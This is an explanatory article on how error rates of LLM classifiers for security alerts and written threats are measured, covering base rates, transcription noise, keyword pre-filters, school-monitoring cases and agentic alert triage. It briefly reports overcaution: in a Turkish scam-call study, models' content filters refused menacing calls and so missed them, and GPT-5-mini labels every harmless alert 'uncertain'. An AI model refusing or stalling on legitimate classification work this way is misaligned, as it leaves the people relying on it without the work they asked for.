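# Error rates and human review of language models that flag security threats

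## What these classifiers do and how their errors are counted

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs, but the models can also sort items into categories. An LLM classifier is a model that receives an item and a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a message is a threat or harmless, and its answer is used as a verdict. Organisations use LLM classifiers for two security jobs. One is triaging alerts from tools that monitor computer systems, where the verdict determines whether a person investigates an alert. The other is flagging threats that people write in messages, chats and transcripts. The two jobs involve different data and staff, but their error rates are calculated the same way.

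### Security alerts

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team, in-house or hired, that monitors an organisation's systems and responds to attacks on them. Most of its work starts from alerts, which are notices from a detection tool that some activity matched a suspicious pattern. A security information and event management system (SIEM) collects alerts from many tools in one searchable store, and analysts work through them in tiers. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division, in which tier 1 does the first triage, tier 2 investigates incidents, and tier 3 does forensics and hunts for threats. Tier 1 handles most of the alerts, and LLM classifiers are meant to reduce its workload.

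*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports alert counts from one SOC, at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Its network monitor raised 115.6 million alerts between April 2018 and July 2022, or 24,000 to 134,000 a day, for a team of nine. About one in 10,000 alerts was related to a successful attack. The centre runs an unusually open research network, and the count leaves out alerts from individual computers, so a bank's figures might look different. SOCs rarely release such data, so this is one of the few real counts.

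Most of the other alerts were not errors by the detection tool. Yang and colleagues classed 49% as benign triggers, meaning that the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation, such as an outdated Java version that the organisation keeps for an old system. At least another 27% of the Illinois alerts came from failed attack attempts. The SOC practitioners in *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) also attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers.

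Researchers differ in whether they count failed break-ins as real threats, since these are malicious but may leave an analyst nothing to do. Real threats make up more than a quarter of the Illinois alerts if failed attempts are included, and one in 10,000 if they aren't. The same classifier returning the same verdicts would therefore have very different error rates under the two definitions.

Designs differ in what they give the model. The simplest input is the alert record alone, with named fields such as username, IP address, city, operating system, command line and risk score. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) requires a verdict of "actionable" or "non-actionable" in return, along with a short rationale and a list of the accounts, addresses and files involved. For a non-actionable alert, the model must also pick a reason: expected behaviour, a flawed rule, faulty data or too little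 evidence. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) supplies an alert that merges several weak signals, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background on the people and machines concerned. The model returns a verdict, a confidence figure and the identifiers of the events it relied on. In the basic version, a "benign" verdict with a confidence of 0.7 or more closes the alert. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) provides a single alert and a set of search tools. The model must retrieve its own evidence from the SIEM before it returns "escalate" or "dismiss" with a justification.

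### Threats in messages and chats

A classifier for written threats receives a message or a whole conversation, along with instructions on what counts as a threat. A public example is gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that OpenAI released in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, the developer writes a policy in ordinary language, and the model receives that policy with each text it classifies. The model also produces a chain of reasoning that the developer can inspect.

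A flag of this kind normally goes to a person. According to the German broadcaster DW, OpenAI says that automated systems scan ChatGPT content in real time and pass serious cases to human reviewers, and that the company may share information with the police if a threat is credible.

### Keyword lists, trained classifiers and language models

Older tools for both jobs work by matching. A keyword list flags any message that contains "bomb", and a detection signature flags any event that fits a known-bad pattern. Matching is very fast, and anyone can see why a rule fired. In Canale's simulated environment, 29 signatures took about a microsecond per event, while language models took between 0.9 and 6 seconds per alert. But matching can miss threats that use none of the listed words and flag harmless messages that do use them. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models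 in Content Moderation* (2026) gives examples of harmful text that expresses hostility without threat wording, through a generalisation about a group or a wish that migrants had stayed at home. No keyword list would catch these. Language models can miss them too, apparently for the same reason, so the two methods differ in degree.

To train a statistical classifier, people label thousands of messages as threatening or harmless, a program turns each message into numbers (by weighting its word counts, for instance), and a fitting procedure finds the combination of numbers that best separates the two groups. This method needs many examples, and real threats are scarce. Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts*, could assemble only 915 threatening texts from two existing collections. Traditional classifiers run quickly and cheaply, but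 a change of policy usually means retraining them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. If an LLM classifier takes its policy as text, the developer can edit the text instead of retraining the model.

OpenAI acknowledges two drawbacks of that flexible approach in its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still perform better, and gpt-oss-safeguard can need a lot of time and computing power. The two approaches also overlap. Nguyen and colleagues further trained ready-made language models on labelled threats, so the results are both trained classifiers and LLM classifiers.

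### The four outcomes

Take a service that carries 100,000 messages a day, of which 10 are real threats. Suppose that its classifier flags 95% of the threats and 1% of the harmless messages. An average day then looks like this, with the counts rounded:

| | Flagged | Dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threat | 9.5 (true positives) | 0.5 (false negatives) | 10 |
| Harmless | 1,000 (false positives) | 98,990 (true negatives) | 99,990 |
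| Total | 1,009.5 | 98,990.5 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of real threats that the classifier flags, here 9.5 out of 10, or 95%. The false-negative rate is the remaining 5%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the classifier flags, here 1,000 out of 99,990, or 1%. Each rate is calculated from a single row of the table, so it stays the same if threats become rarer.

The other two measures come from the columns, and they do change. Precision, the share of flagged messages that are real threats, is 9.5 out of 1,009.5, or 0.94%. Negative predictive value, the share of dismissed messages that are harmless, is 98,990 out of 98,990.5, or 99.9995%. Researchers often combine precision and recall into one figure, the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. It is low whenever either is low, and in this example it is under 2%.

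Writers use "false-positive rate" with different denominators, so a published rate is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator. Practitioners often mean the share of alerts that turn out to be false, which is one minus precision. In the table above, the false-positive rate is 1% and the share of false flags is 99% for the same day. Wei and colleagues use the term in the looser, practitioners' sense when they cite rates approaching 99% in SOCs, but for their own system they compute the rate over verdicts of "non-actionable", which is a third denominator.

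### Precision and the base rate

The base rate is the share of all items that are real threats before any classifier has looked at them. Call it *b*, and write *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate. Out of *N* messages, *bN* are threats, and the classifier flags *rbN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* messages are harmless, and the classifier wrongly flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of those. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, and *N* cancels out:

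precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Bayes' rule converts the probability of a flag given a threat into the probability of a threat given a flag. With a base rate of 0.0001, recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, the probability that a flag is a real threat is 0.000095 / (0.000095 + 0.009999), or just under 1%. Reviewers would open about 106 flags for each real threat they found.

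Raising recall to 100%, so that the classifier caught every threat, would increase precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would increase precision to about 9% and leave about 100 false flags a day. For half of all flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless message in 10,500.

Stefan Axelsson brought the base-rate argument into computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The fallacy is people's tendency to ignore the base rate, which he introduces with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people outnumber sick ones by so much that false positives far outnumber true positives.

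Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that logs a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. The base rate is therefore two intrusion records in 100,000. If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are real. If the false-positive rate is one in 1,000, only about 2% are real. He concluded that the false-positive rate limits an intrusion detector's usefulness far more than the detection rate does. He also expected that a security officer would soon learn to ignore all alarms if most were false. He had no experiments on security staff and based this expectation on research into operators of power stations, paper mills and ships.

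His installation was hypothetical, but the later count from Illinois supports the assumption behind it and may even suggest a worse problem. Axelsson's two in 100,000 referred to raw activity, before any detector had filtered it. Yang and colleagues found one in 10,000 among alerts, after a detection tool had already set aside most harmless activity. An LLM classifier at the triage stage therefore starts from a base rate nearly as unfavourable as Axelsson's, and the same as the 10 threats in 100,000 messages above.

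The formula treats items one at a time, but attacks seldom produce only one item. When an intruder took over a database server at the Illinois centre in November 2021, the server's behaviour set off more than 1,000 alerts. A triage model could dismiss nearly all of them and still lead analysts to the intruder through one that it escalated, so recall per alert can make a system look worse than it is. Canale therefore counts recall per attack and precision per alert. A triage model's recall can also overstate how well the defence as a whole works. Of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues matched against the alert data, 4 had left no network alert, so no triage of those alerts could have found them.

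### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. The classifier in the example is 99.0% accurate. A program that never flagged a message would be 99.99% accurate, since it would be wrong about only 10 messages in 100,000. Negative predictive value can be nearly as misleading, because the same program would also score 99.99% on that. Axelsson also noticed that when intrusions are rare, the absence of an alarm looks reassuring however poor the detector is.

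In one of their tests, Nguyen and colleagues mixed their 915 threats with 10,000 harmless texts. A traditional method based on word associations reached 91.48% accuracy with an F1 score of 6.06%. Its reported scores imply that it caught 3 of the 95 threats in the test portion and raised one false flag. Labeling every text harmless would have been 91.3% accurate. The best language model in the same test, a fine-tuned Llama-2, reached 98.26% accuracy, only about seven points higher than the traditional method, but its scores correspond to 82 threats caught with 6 false flags.

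Llama-2's precision in that test was 93%, but it would be much lower on the message service, where threats make up 0.01% of traffic, compared with almost 9% of the test portion. By Bayes' rule, if recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, this change in base rate alone would reduce precision to about 1.4%. That figure is only a rough guide, because six false flags are too few to estimate the false-positive rate with any confidence, and everyday chat may be easier or harder to classify than the test texts.

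### What each error costs

Each false positive takes time to review. At five minutes per flag, the 1,000 false flags in the worked example would fill a working day for ten people, who would find nine or ten threats. People who see mostly false alarms also pay less attention to the next one. Yang and colleagues cite the data breach at the American retailer Target, where security tools had raised alerts beforehand but the SOC missed them. Falsely flagging a written message can also harm the person who wrote it, who may lose an account or come to the attention of the police over a joke.

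A false negative has no immediate consequences, which is a large part of the problem. Tsegai and colleagues point out that a closed alert may get no further review, so the attack behind it continues. A reviewer sees every false positive and has a chance to recognise it, but nobody opens the dismissed items. An organisation can therefore calculate its precision from its ordinary records, but not its recall.

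People as well as models can wrongly dismiss a threat, and the mistake often comes to light only through the harm that follows. OpenAI later explained in a letter to a Canadian minister that its automated system detected a ChatGPT account in June 2025, and that human reviewers then considered whether to refer it to the police. The company banned the account but did not refer it, because it judged that the activity did not meet its threshold. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports police allegations that the 18-year-old behind the account killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge the following February. The account would still count as a true positive in a tally of the automated system's verdicts.

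## Noisy text: how messages are wrongly flagged or missed

The text that an LLM classifier receives often differs slightly from what a person said or wrote. Software has recorded it, may have converted it from speech or an image, has usually cut it out of a longer conversation, and may have checked it against a word list. Each step can remove information that the verdict depends on. For example, someone who says "I'm going to kill him" in a voice chat may be threatening a person, talking about an opponent in a game, or complaining about an annoying brother. The words are the same in each case, so a correct verdict depends on the context.

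### From recording to transcript

Anything the system fails to record is missing from every later step. Monitoring software may cover a school account but not a private phone, or a recording may begin after friends have mentioned which game they are playing, so that a sentence about the game looks like a threat. A better model can't recover the missing context. Only a person who goes back to the source or asks the people involved can correct the error.

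Automatic speech recognition then turns speech into text. If it transcribes "I'm going to kill him" as "I'm going to bill him", the transcript no longer contains the threat. *Beyond WER* (2026), a study of accented conversation, sorts errors into six categories: sound-alike words ("tea break" becomes "the break"), garbled names, gibberish, invented content that nobody spoke, omitted words, and audio too poor for any transcriber. The last two count as potentially unrecoverable. A garbled name could matter a great deal in a threat, because it may be the target's.

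Sound-alike errors are hard to notice when the output is an ordinary sentence. In an example from *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), the speech recogniser turned the command "Heat down" into "Feet down", and the language model given the transcript predicted the wrong object and action. A model given the audio directly could often recover the meaning, but in another example it replaced "rap" with "rock".

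A language model can sometimes work out what a speaker said from the surrounding words. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) tested this on spoken questions at increasing noise levels. The transcription error rate stayed below 7% while the speech was at least 5 decibels louder than the noise, and those transcripts were nearly good enough for the model to answer from. When the noise was 10 decibels louder than the speech, the error rate reached 50%, and stronger language models repaired little of the damage. Asking an LLM to correct the transcript first is also risky. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) found that correctors without access to the audio also introduce errors into correct transcripts.

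Even a perfect transcript leaves out tone of voice. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) gives the example "Sorry, I cannot do it for you", which can sound neutral or abusive depending on the speaker's tone. In *Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs*, Chiba, Luo and colleagues (2026) added non-verbal cues as text to transcripts of support hotline calls so that a language model could use them. Without this step, a transcript would omit a laugh after "I'm going to kill him". Losing such cues occasionally helps. In *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026), one model rated anxiety slightly better from a rougher transcript because the recogniser had dropped the "erm"s that the model treated as signs of anxiety.

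Screenshots and scanned notes go through character recognition, which confuses similar shapes and may turn "kill" into "ki11". A keyword list that needs an exact match will miss this, but a language model will probably still interpret the word correctly if it receives the text.

Eren, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams*, measured how much transcription errors change the verdict. They took 50 scam calls and 50 harmless calls from YouTube and gave them to seven models from the Gemini, GPT-4o and Qwen families. Each model classified every call in three forms: raw audio, an automatic transcript, and the same transcript after a fluent Turkish speaker had corrected it. Their reported precision and recall imply these totals across the seven models:

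| Input | Scams missed (of 350 verdicts) | Harmless calls flagged (of 350 verdicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic transcript | 6 (1.7%) | 0 |
| Corrected transcript | 4 (1.1%) | 0 |
| Raw audio | 17 (4.9%) | 6 (1.7%) |

Correcting the transcripts made almost no difference. The models did worse on audio mainly because their content filters refused calls with profanity, intimidation or police impersonation, and the researchers counted each refusal of a scam call as a miss. Any system that treats a refusal as "no threat" would miss the most menacing scam calls in the same way.

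These results may not carry over to short threats. A scam call usually makes its purpose clear over many sentences, so one misheard word rarely matters, but mishearing "kill" in "I'm going to kill him" could hide the threat. The test was also small, and the scam videos had been labelled as scams by their uploaders, so the calls may be unusually clear examples.

### Splitting the conversation

Software often cuts a long recording or chat into segments before classifying it. If a boundary falls between "I'm going to kill him" and "if he beats me at chess again", the first segment looks like a threat when the whole sentence is a joke. A boundary can also hide a real threat, for instance by separating it from an earlier message that names the victim and the place.

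Segment boundaries are less accurate when the transcript is poor. *Reading Between the Waves* (2026) tested how well software could divide video transcripts by topic, using transcripts from speech recognisers of different quality. With the weakest recogniser, which got about 38% of words wrong, the F1 score of a text-only method was 12.8 points lower than with the original transcripts. A method that also used the audio lost 5.8 points. The classifier can compensate for a misplaced boundary only if it also receives the neighbouring segments.

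### Keyword filters before the model

Running a commercial LLM on every message can be too expensive, so some systems use a keyword filter to select the messages that the model will see. Such a filter limits the recall of the whole system. Suppose that 100 real threats arrive and the filter passes 80 of them. A model with 95% recall then flags 76:

overall recall = filter recall × model recall = 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76

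Even with a perfect model, overall recall would be only 80%, because the model would never receive the other 20 threats. An organisation that tested the model only on messages that passed the filter would measure 95% recall and wouldn't notice those 20.

An 80% filter may be optimistic. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (Carpenter, Samori and colleagues, 2026) compared four LLMs with six word lists. The language problem is similar for drugs, because ordinary words have a second meaning and people invent new terms to avoid detection. Of 4,062 hand-labelled tweets, 114 were about opioids. The lists found between 5% and 39% of these, and the LLMs found between 69% and 97%. GPT-4's recall is probably overstated, since the researchers checked every tweet it had marked as relevant or unsure but only a sample of those it had dismissed, but the gap is still large.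 Filtering the tweets with even the best list before giving them to a model would have capped recall at 39%.

Most of the lists did better on precision. Four of the six scored between 84% and 100%, higher than any of the LLMs, although the worst list managed only 5%. Adding ambiguous words to a list lets in a lot of irrelevant text. Of 5,895 tweets containing "smack", which can mean heroin or a blow, only 28 were about opioids. Carpenter and colleagues then had the LLMs classify all 5,895. Counting "unsure" as a dismissal, their tables give these error rates:

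| Model | Opioid tweets missed (of 28) | Other tweets flagged (of 5,867) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 (11%) | 5 (0.09%) | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 (11%) | 8 (0.14%) | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 5 (18%) | 9 (0.15%) | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 (4%) | 45 (0.77%) | 38% |

A model can remove nearly all of a keyword filter's false positives, but it cannot recover the threats the filter missed. If an organisation must use a filter, a broad keyword list with many false matches is safer than a narrow one, although the model then costs more to run.

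To imitate slang too new for any list, the researchers took 80 opioid tweets and 80 harmless ones and replaced the ambiguous words with Pokémon names. The LLMs' average recall on these was 59%, with 98% precision, or about one false flag among the 80 harmless tweets. On the original wording, their accuracy had been at least 90%. The LLMs could therefore identify more than half of the opioid tweets from context alone, but unfamiliar slang still caused many misses.

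### Harmless text that resembles a threat

Once a message such as "I'm going to kill him" reaches the model, the remaining false positives come from how the model interprets it. A language model can give too much weight to one alarming word, such as "kill", much as a keyword list does. *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025), a study of spam in text messages, attributes some false positives to words that are common in scams, and others to links and phone numbers, which harmless messages also contain.

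Models can misclassify text that quotes hate speech in order to condemn it. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, gave three small open models sentences of this kind, such as one calling anyone who says "I hate gay people" a bigot. Llama-3, the best of the three overall, misclassified 93.75% of them.

Newer systems may handle such cases much better. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, gambling harm and bullying. LLMs wrote the 2,332 test cases, including harmless ones designed to resemble harmful ones. On English text, the service missed 11.4% of harmful cases and flagged 1.3% of harmless ones. Across all languages, it flagged none of the 133 warnings and educational texts or the 126 accounts of past incidents. Most of its false positives were messages made harmless by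 removing the harmful element but keeping most of the wording. It flagged 5.8% of these messages.

These results warrant caution. A firm hired by the vendor paid for the study, although Tuzhykov reports that the vendor had no editorial control. He also tested the service as a black box, so it may not be purely an LLM classifier. Recall fell to 68% on a small control set written by an LLM that wrote none of the other cases, so the service might also miss more in messages written by people.

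A message that reports someone else's threat can be wrongly flagged or missed. If a student writes "He says he's going to kill him", a classifier may wrongly treat the student as the person making the threat. But if it dismisses the message as reporting, people who could intervene won't see it. Tuzhykov counted reports of ongoing harm as cases that a moderator should see. The service missed 36% of the 107 bystander reports, compared with 5% of the 814 messages from perpetrators. He had not used the vendor's settings for reports of harm, which might have improved the result.

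Precision can be low on real conversations too. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), an LLM flagged 133 messages from people to chatbots as expressing violent thoughts. Two researchers read all 133 and confirmed 82, so 38% of the flags were wrong. Of the flags for suicidal thoughts, 15% were wrong.

### Threats that resemble harmless text

Some threats contain no threatening words. "He won't be in school on Monday" could mean that a boy has a dentist's appointment or that someone plans to attack him. In the *SITO* test, the service missed 11.8% of subtle cases and 6.4% of overt ones. It performed worst when the harmful act had not yet become a request. It missed 41% of cases of love bombing, in which a scammer showers the victim with affection before asking for money, and a third of cases of rumour-spreading and social exclusion, though each group had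 fewer than 40 cases. Very short messages are also difficult because they give the model little context, according to *SpaLLM-Guard*.

Writers can also disguise words by misspelling them. A filter that matches the exact word "kill" would miss "I'm going to k1ll him." A language model can do better, but Mistral, another of the models that Melis and colleagues tested, still misclassified about 21% of hateful sentences with altered spellings when the prompt included no definition.

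The evidence on other languages is mixed. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a study of Bengali social media, LLMs missed on average 80% of the posts that people had labelled hateful and 75% of those labelled sarcastic. There were only 46 hateful and 35 sarcastic posts, but the models clearly tended to default to labels such as "No" or "Neutral". The service in the *SITO* test caught 93% of harmful cases in Ukrainian and 98% in Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian, compared with 89% in English. But it also flagged 4.3% of harmless messages in original Ukrainian text, compared with 1.3% in English. Developers can't assume that a model will perform as well in one language as in another, and checking is difficult because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, threatening texts are especially scarce in languages with few digital resources.

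### Long documents

Long inputs can produce both kinds of error at once. Security teams read threat intelligence reports, which describe past attacks and the groups behind them, to learn what to look for and which software to repair. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, gave 350 of these reports to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2. The reports averaged 3,009 words, and the longest had 21,569. The models had to extract facts rather than give a verdict, so a false positive here is a wrong item in the answer and a false negative is a missing one. Without examples or further training, the three models scored as follows:

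| Item to extract | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the attacking group | 87–89% | 87–89% |
| Campaign (group and starting date) | 72–77% | 72–77% |
| Vulnerabilities exploited | 67–72% | 87–90% |
| Method of attack | 53–68% | 74–83% |

A security team that relied on the models would have missed at least one in ten of the vulnerabilities, and about three in ten of those it listed would have been wrong. Mezzi and colleagues attribute these errors to other material in the reports. A report on one group may mention other groups that used the same method, or older attacks by the same group, and the models confused these with the attack in question.

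Earlier studies reported precision of 83% to 89%, but on inputs of about 20 to 100 words. The comparison suggests that tests on short texts overstate how well models perform. It doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the earlier studies also used different datasets and tasks. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Adding worked examples to the prompt improved all three models' F1 scores for vulnerabilities. Further training raised Gemini's score for attack methods from 71% to 87% but lowered most of the other scores.

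In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute models' errors more to the evidence, which is scattered across many sources and keeps changing, than to general failings such as invented facts. If they are right, a better model would solve only part of the problem. Long chat transcripts probably cause similar errors, since the line that explains "I'm going to kill him" may be thousands of words away, among remarks about other people.

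### School monitoring

Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to scan what students write on school accounts and devices. The companies rarely publish how often their alerts are wrong, but the Associated Press obtained data from Lawrence, Kansas, through a public records request. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. Homework accounted for over 200 of these false alarms. One student said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because the essay contained the words "mental health".

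Fiction also causes false alarms. *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an investigation by AP and the Seattle Times republished by Value the Markets, describes a student in Vancouver, Washington, whose principal called her in over a short story with a mildly violent scene. Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students in her district, roughly 10% of enrolment, within a year.

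Gaggle's software may not be an LLM. AP's reporting refers only to artificial intelligence, and Newsday's summary of the investigation mentions "machine-learning algorithms", which could mean a trained classifier. According to the AI Incident Database, the company says that trained staff check flagged material for false positives before telling a school, but a lawsuit by Lawrence students alleges that outside contractors do the checking. If staff check every flag, the Lawrence figure describes alerts that had already passed human review, and the software alone would have lower precision. The number of real threats that Gaggle missed is unknown.

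An alert can have serious consequences even when it concerns real distress. In Polk County, Florida, a district of more than 100,000 students, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. These led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under the Baker Act, a state law that lets authorities require a mental health evaluation for people who may be a danger to themselves or others. Lurye reports no arrests for Polk County, and the figures don't show how many of the 72 students were in danger.

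AP reports that in August 2023, friends of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, and one asked about her plans for Thursday. She replied, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Her school used Gaggle, and police arrested her that morning. Her family's lawsuit says officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her mother says the girl spent the night in a cell. A court later confined her to her home for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychological evaluation. Her mother called the message wrong and stupid but said the context showed it was no threat, and she blamed technology that picks up words without their context.

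Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, replied that the product is meant to find early warning signs before a problem reaches the police, and that the school system had not used it that way. He wished the school had treated the case as "a teachable moment". Officials in Lawrence said they take concerns seriously and that the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. They also adjusted its settings to reduce false alerts.

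### Disagreement over what counts as a threat

Whether the Tennessee alert was a false positive depends on how "threat" is defined. If a threat requires intent, the alert was a false positive, because the girl apparently did not intend to hurt anyone. But Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police, and a reader who judged only the wording could call the flag correct. Researchers face the same problem when they label test data, so part of the error they measure is disagreement between people.

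*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that, in seven studies with fairly reliable human labels, 13 LLMs agreed with a human on about 89% of clear texts but only 66% of texts that divided other humans. The LLMs also disagreed more with one another on those texts. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of LLMs gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of items from a public safety dataset.

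In the opioid study, the four models wrongly flagged 67 "smack" tweets, counting a tweet once for each model that flagged it. In 46 of those cases, including all five of GPT-5's false positives, the human labeller had marked the tweet "unsure", which the scoring treats as not about opioids. The labeller was also sometimes wrong. She marked a tweet that mentioned "actavis" as irrelevant, but all four models flagged it, and the researchers later found that Actavis had made the codeine syrup used in a drug drink. Uncertain or mistaken labels can therefore make a reported error rate too high or too low, even if the test set is large.

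A precise written definition removes some of the ambiguity. For "I'm going to kill him", the prompt could define a threat as any statement of intent to harm a real person, including reports of someone else's threat but excluding games, fiction and quotations. Human annotators need precise definitions too. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), they tended to file a conversation under one kind of harm when several applied. LLMs avoided this because they judged each definition separately. *Detecting Voice Phishing with Precision* (2025) found that expert criteria in the prompt helped small models more than instructions to reason step by step.

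However, a definition changes both error rates, and not always for the better. When Melis and colleagues added definitions of hate speech to the prompt, Llama-3 missed less hate speech but flagged more harmless text, while Mistral flagged less harmless text. Telling Mistral that some offensive statements are not hate speech reduced its errors on misleading harmless sentences from 35% to 23%. On a test set of 3,901 sentences, Mistral's F1 score, averaged over hateful and harmless text, was 79% without a definition. It rose to 82% with a detailed definition that covered implicit hate, and fell to 74% when a clause on exceptions replaced the one on implicit hate. Llama-3 scored highest on the same sentences when given no definition, possibly because it had seen them in training.

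## Security alerts: what the model looks for before it decides

A security alert seldom contains enough information to judge it on its own, unlike a threatening message, which a reader can often judge from its wording and the conversation around it. An alert about a login from an unfamiliar address could mean a stolen password or an employee on a business trip. Telling them apart requires checking other records before deciding, for example to see whether the same address also tried other accounts, or what the user did after logging in. When a model does the triage, its verdict therefore depends heavily on what it searches for.

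### From alert to verdict

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, split triage into separate steps, which makes the process easy to follow. In their test, an attacker was guessing passwords on a web server, and the alert contained only the words "Suspicious behaviour". The system then worked as follows:

1. A fixed query summarises the network log, counting events and listing the rules and addresses that appear most often.
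2. A language model reads the alert and this summary and plans the search. It picks up to four ready-made queries, may write one database query of its own, and chooses keywords to look for in the login and system logs.
3. Ordinary software checks the queries and runs them on 30 minutes of logs, returning at most five rows for each database query.
4. A second call to the model condenses the results into a short summary.
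5. A third call sees only that summary and returns "malicious", "benign" or "uncertain". It can also ask for one more round of searching.

In one run, the search found 286 failed logins for one user from one address. The summary included this finding, and the verdict was "malicious". If the model had chosen the wrong keywords in step 2, the failed logins would have been missing from both the summary and the input to the final call.

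### Judging the alert alone

To measure how much the searches contributed, Eilertsen and colleagues also skipped them and gave the alert and the opening summary straight to the final step. They ran four small models 100 times each on logs from the attack and 100 times on logs from a quiet period on the same server. The table shows how many runs ended in each verdict, in the order malicious / uncertain / benign:

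| Model | Attack, no searches | Attack, with searches | Quiet period, with searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 / 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0 / 65 / 35 | 95 / 2 / 3 | 1 / 14 / 85 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 / 99 / 1 | 94 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 10 / 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 / 0 / 100 | 81 / 15 / 4 | 0 / 48 / 52 |

Without searches, no model ever called the attack malicious. With them, the models did so in 93% of runs on average. The paper's text describes the failures without searches as benign verdicts, but its results show that three of the four models mostly answered "uncertain". A security operations center would normally pass an uncertain case to a person, so GPT-5-mini would never have missed the attack even without searching, while Gemma would have missed it every time.

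But GPT-5-mini was too cautious to save analysts any work. It labeled every quiet-period run "uncertain", so every harmless alert would have gone to an analyst. Its labels still separated the two cases perfectly, so analysts could have opened the alerts labeled "malicious" first.

These percentages are weak evidence about other attacks. All 100 runs used the same attack and the same invented alert, so they measure how reliably a model repeats one investigation. Hundreds of failed logins are also easy to recognise once a search has found them.

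Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, tested a wider range of alerts, again without surrounding records. They collected 178 alerts from a six-machine laboratory network, 104 from simulated attacks and 74 from harmless activity. Eight LLMs classified each alert as real or not and assigned it a priority of low, medium, high or critical. Several of the LLMs caught most of the attacks, but a linear support vector machine, one of the traditional trained classifiers, had the highest F1 score.

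The LLMs did worse at setting priorities. Some recognised most of the serious alerts but also rated many others as serious, so their precision was low. The scoring probably explains part of this. The "correct" priority was the severity level assigned by the detection tool, which rated 136 of the 178 alerts as low and only 42 as medium or above. At least 62 of the 104 attack alerts were therefore supposed to be rated low. A model that gave one of those a high priority was marked wrong, even though many analysts would have agreed with it. Rieger and colleagues defend the choice as reproducible and close to how busy SOCs already sort their queues. But low precision here means disagreement with the tool, which may sometimes be wrong.

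Looking things up helped less on alerts from working SOCs than in the Oslo test. Wei and colleagues report an F1 score for actionable alerts of 0.61 for a model that read only the alert and 0.66 for one that could also query user records and logs. CORTEX, which divides the investigation among several specialised agents, scored 0.78. The alerts already included details such as the country, command line and risk score, which may be why a model could do fairly well without searching. CORTEX took about two and a half minutes per alert, and the simplest version took 28 seconds.

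The three versions had false-positive rates of 29.8%, 24.9% and 14.2%. Wei and colleagues calculate these rates by dividing by the number of "non-actionable" verdicts, so they seem to be the share of dismissed alerts that were really threats, and they can't be compared with other studies' false-positive rates.

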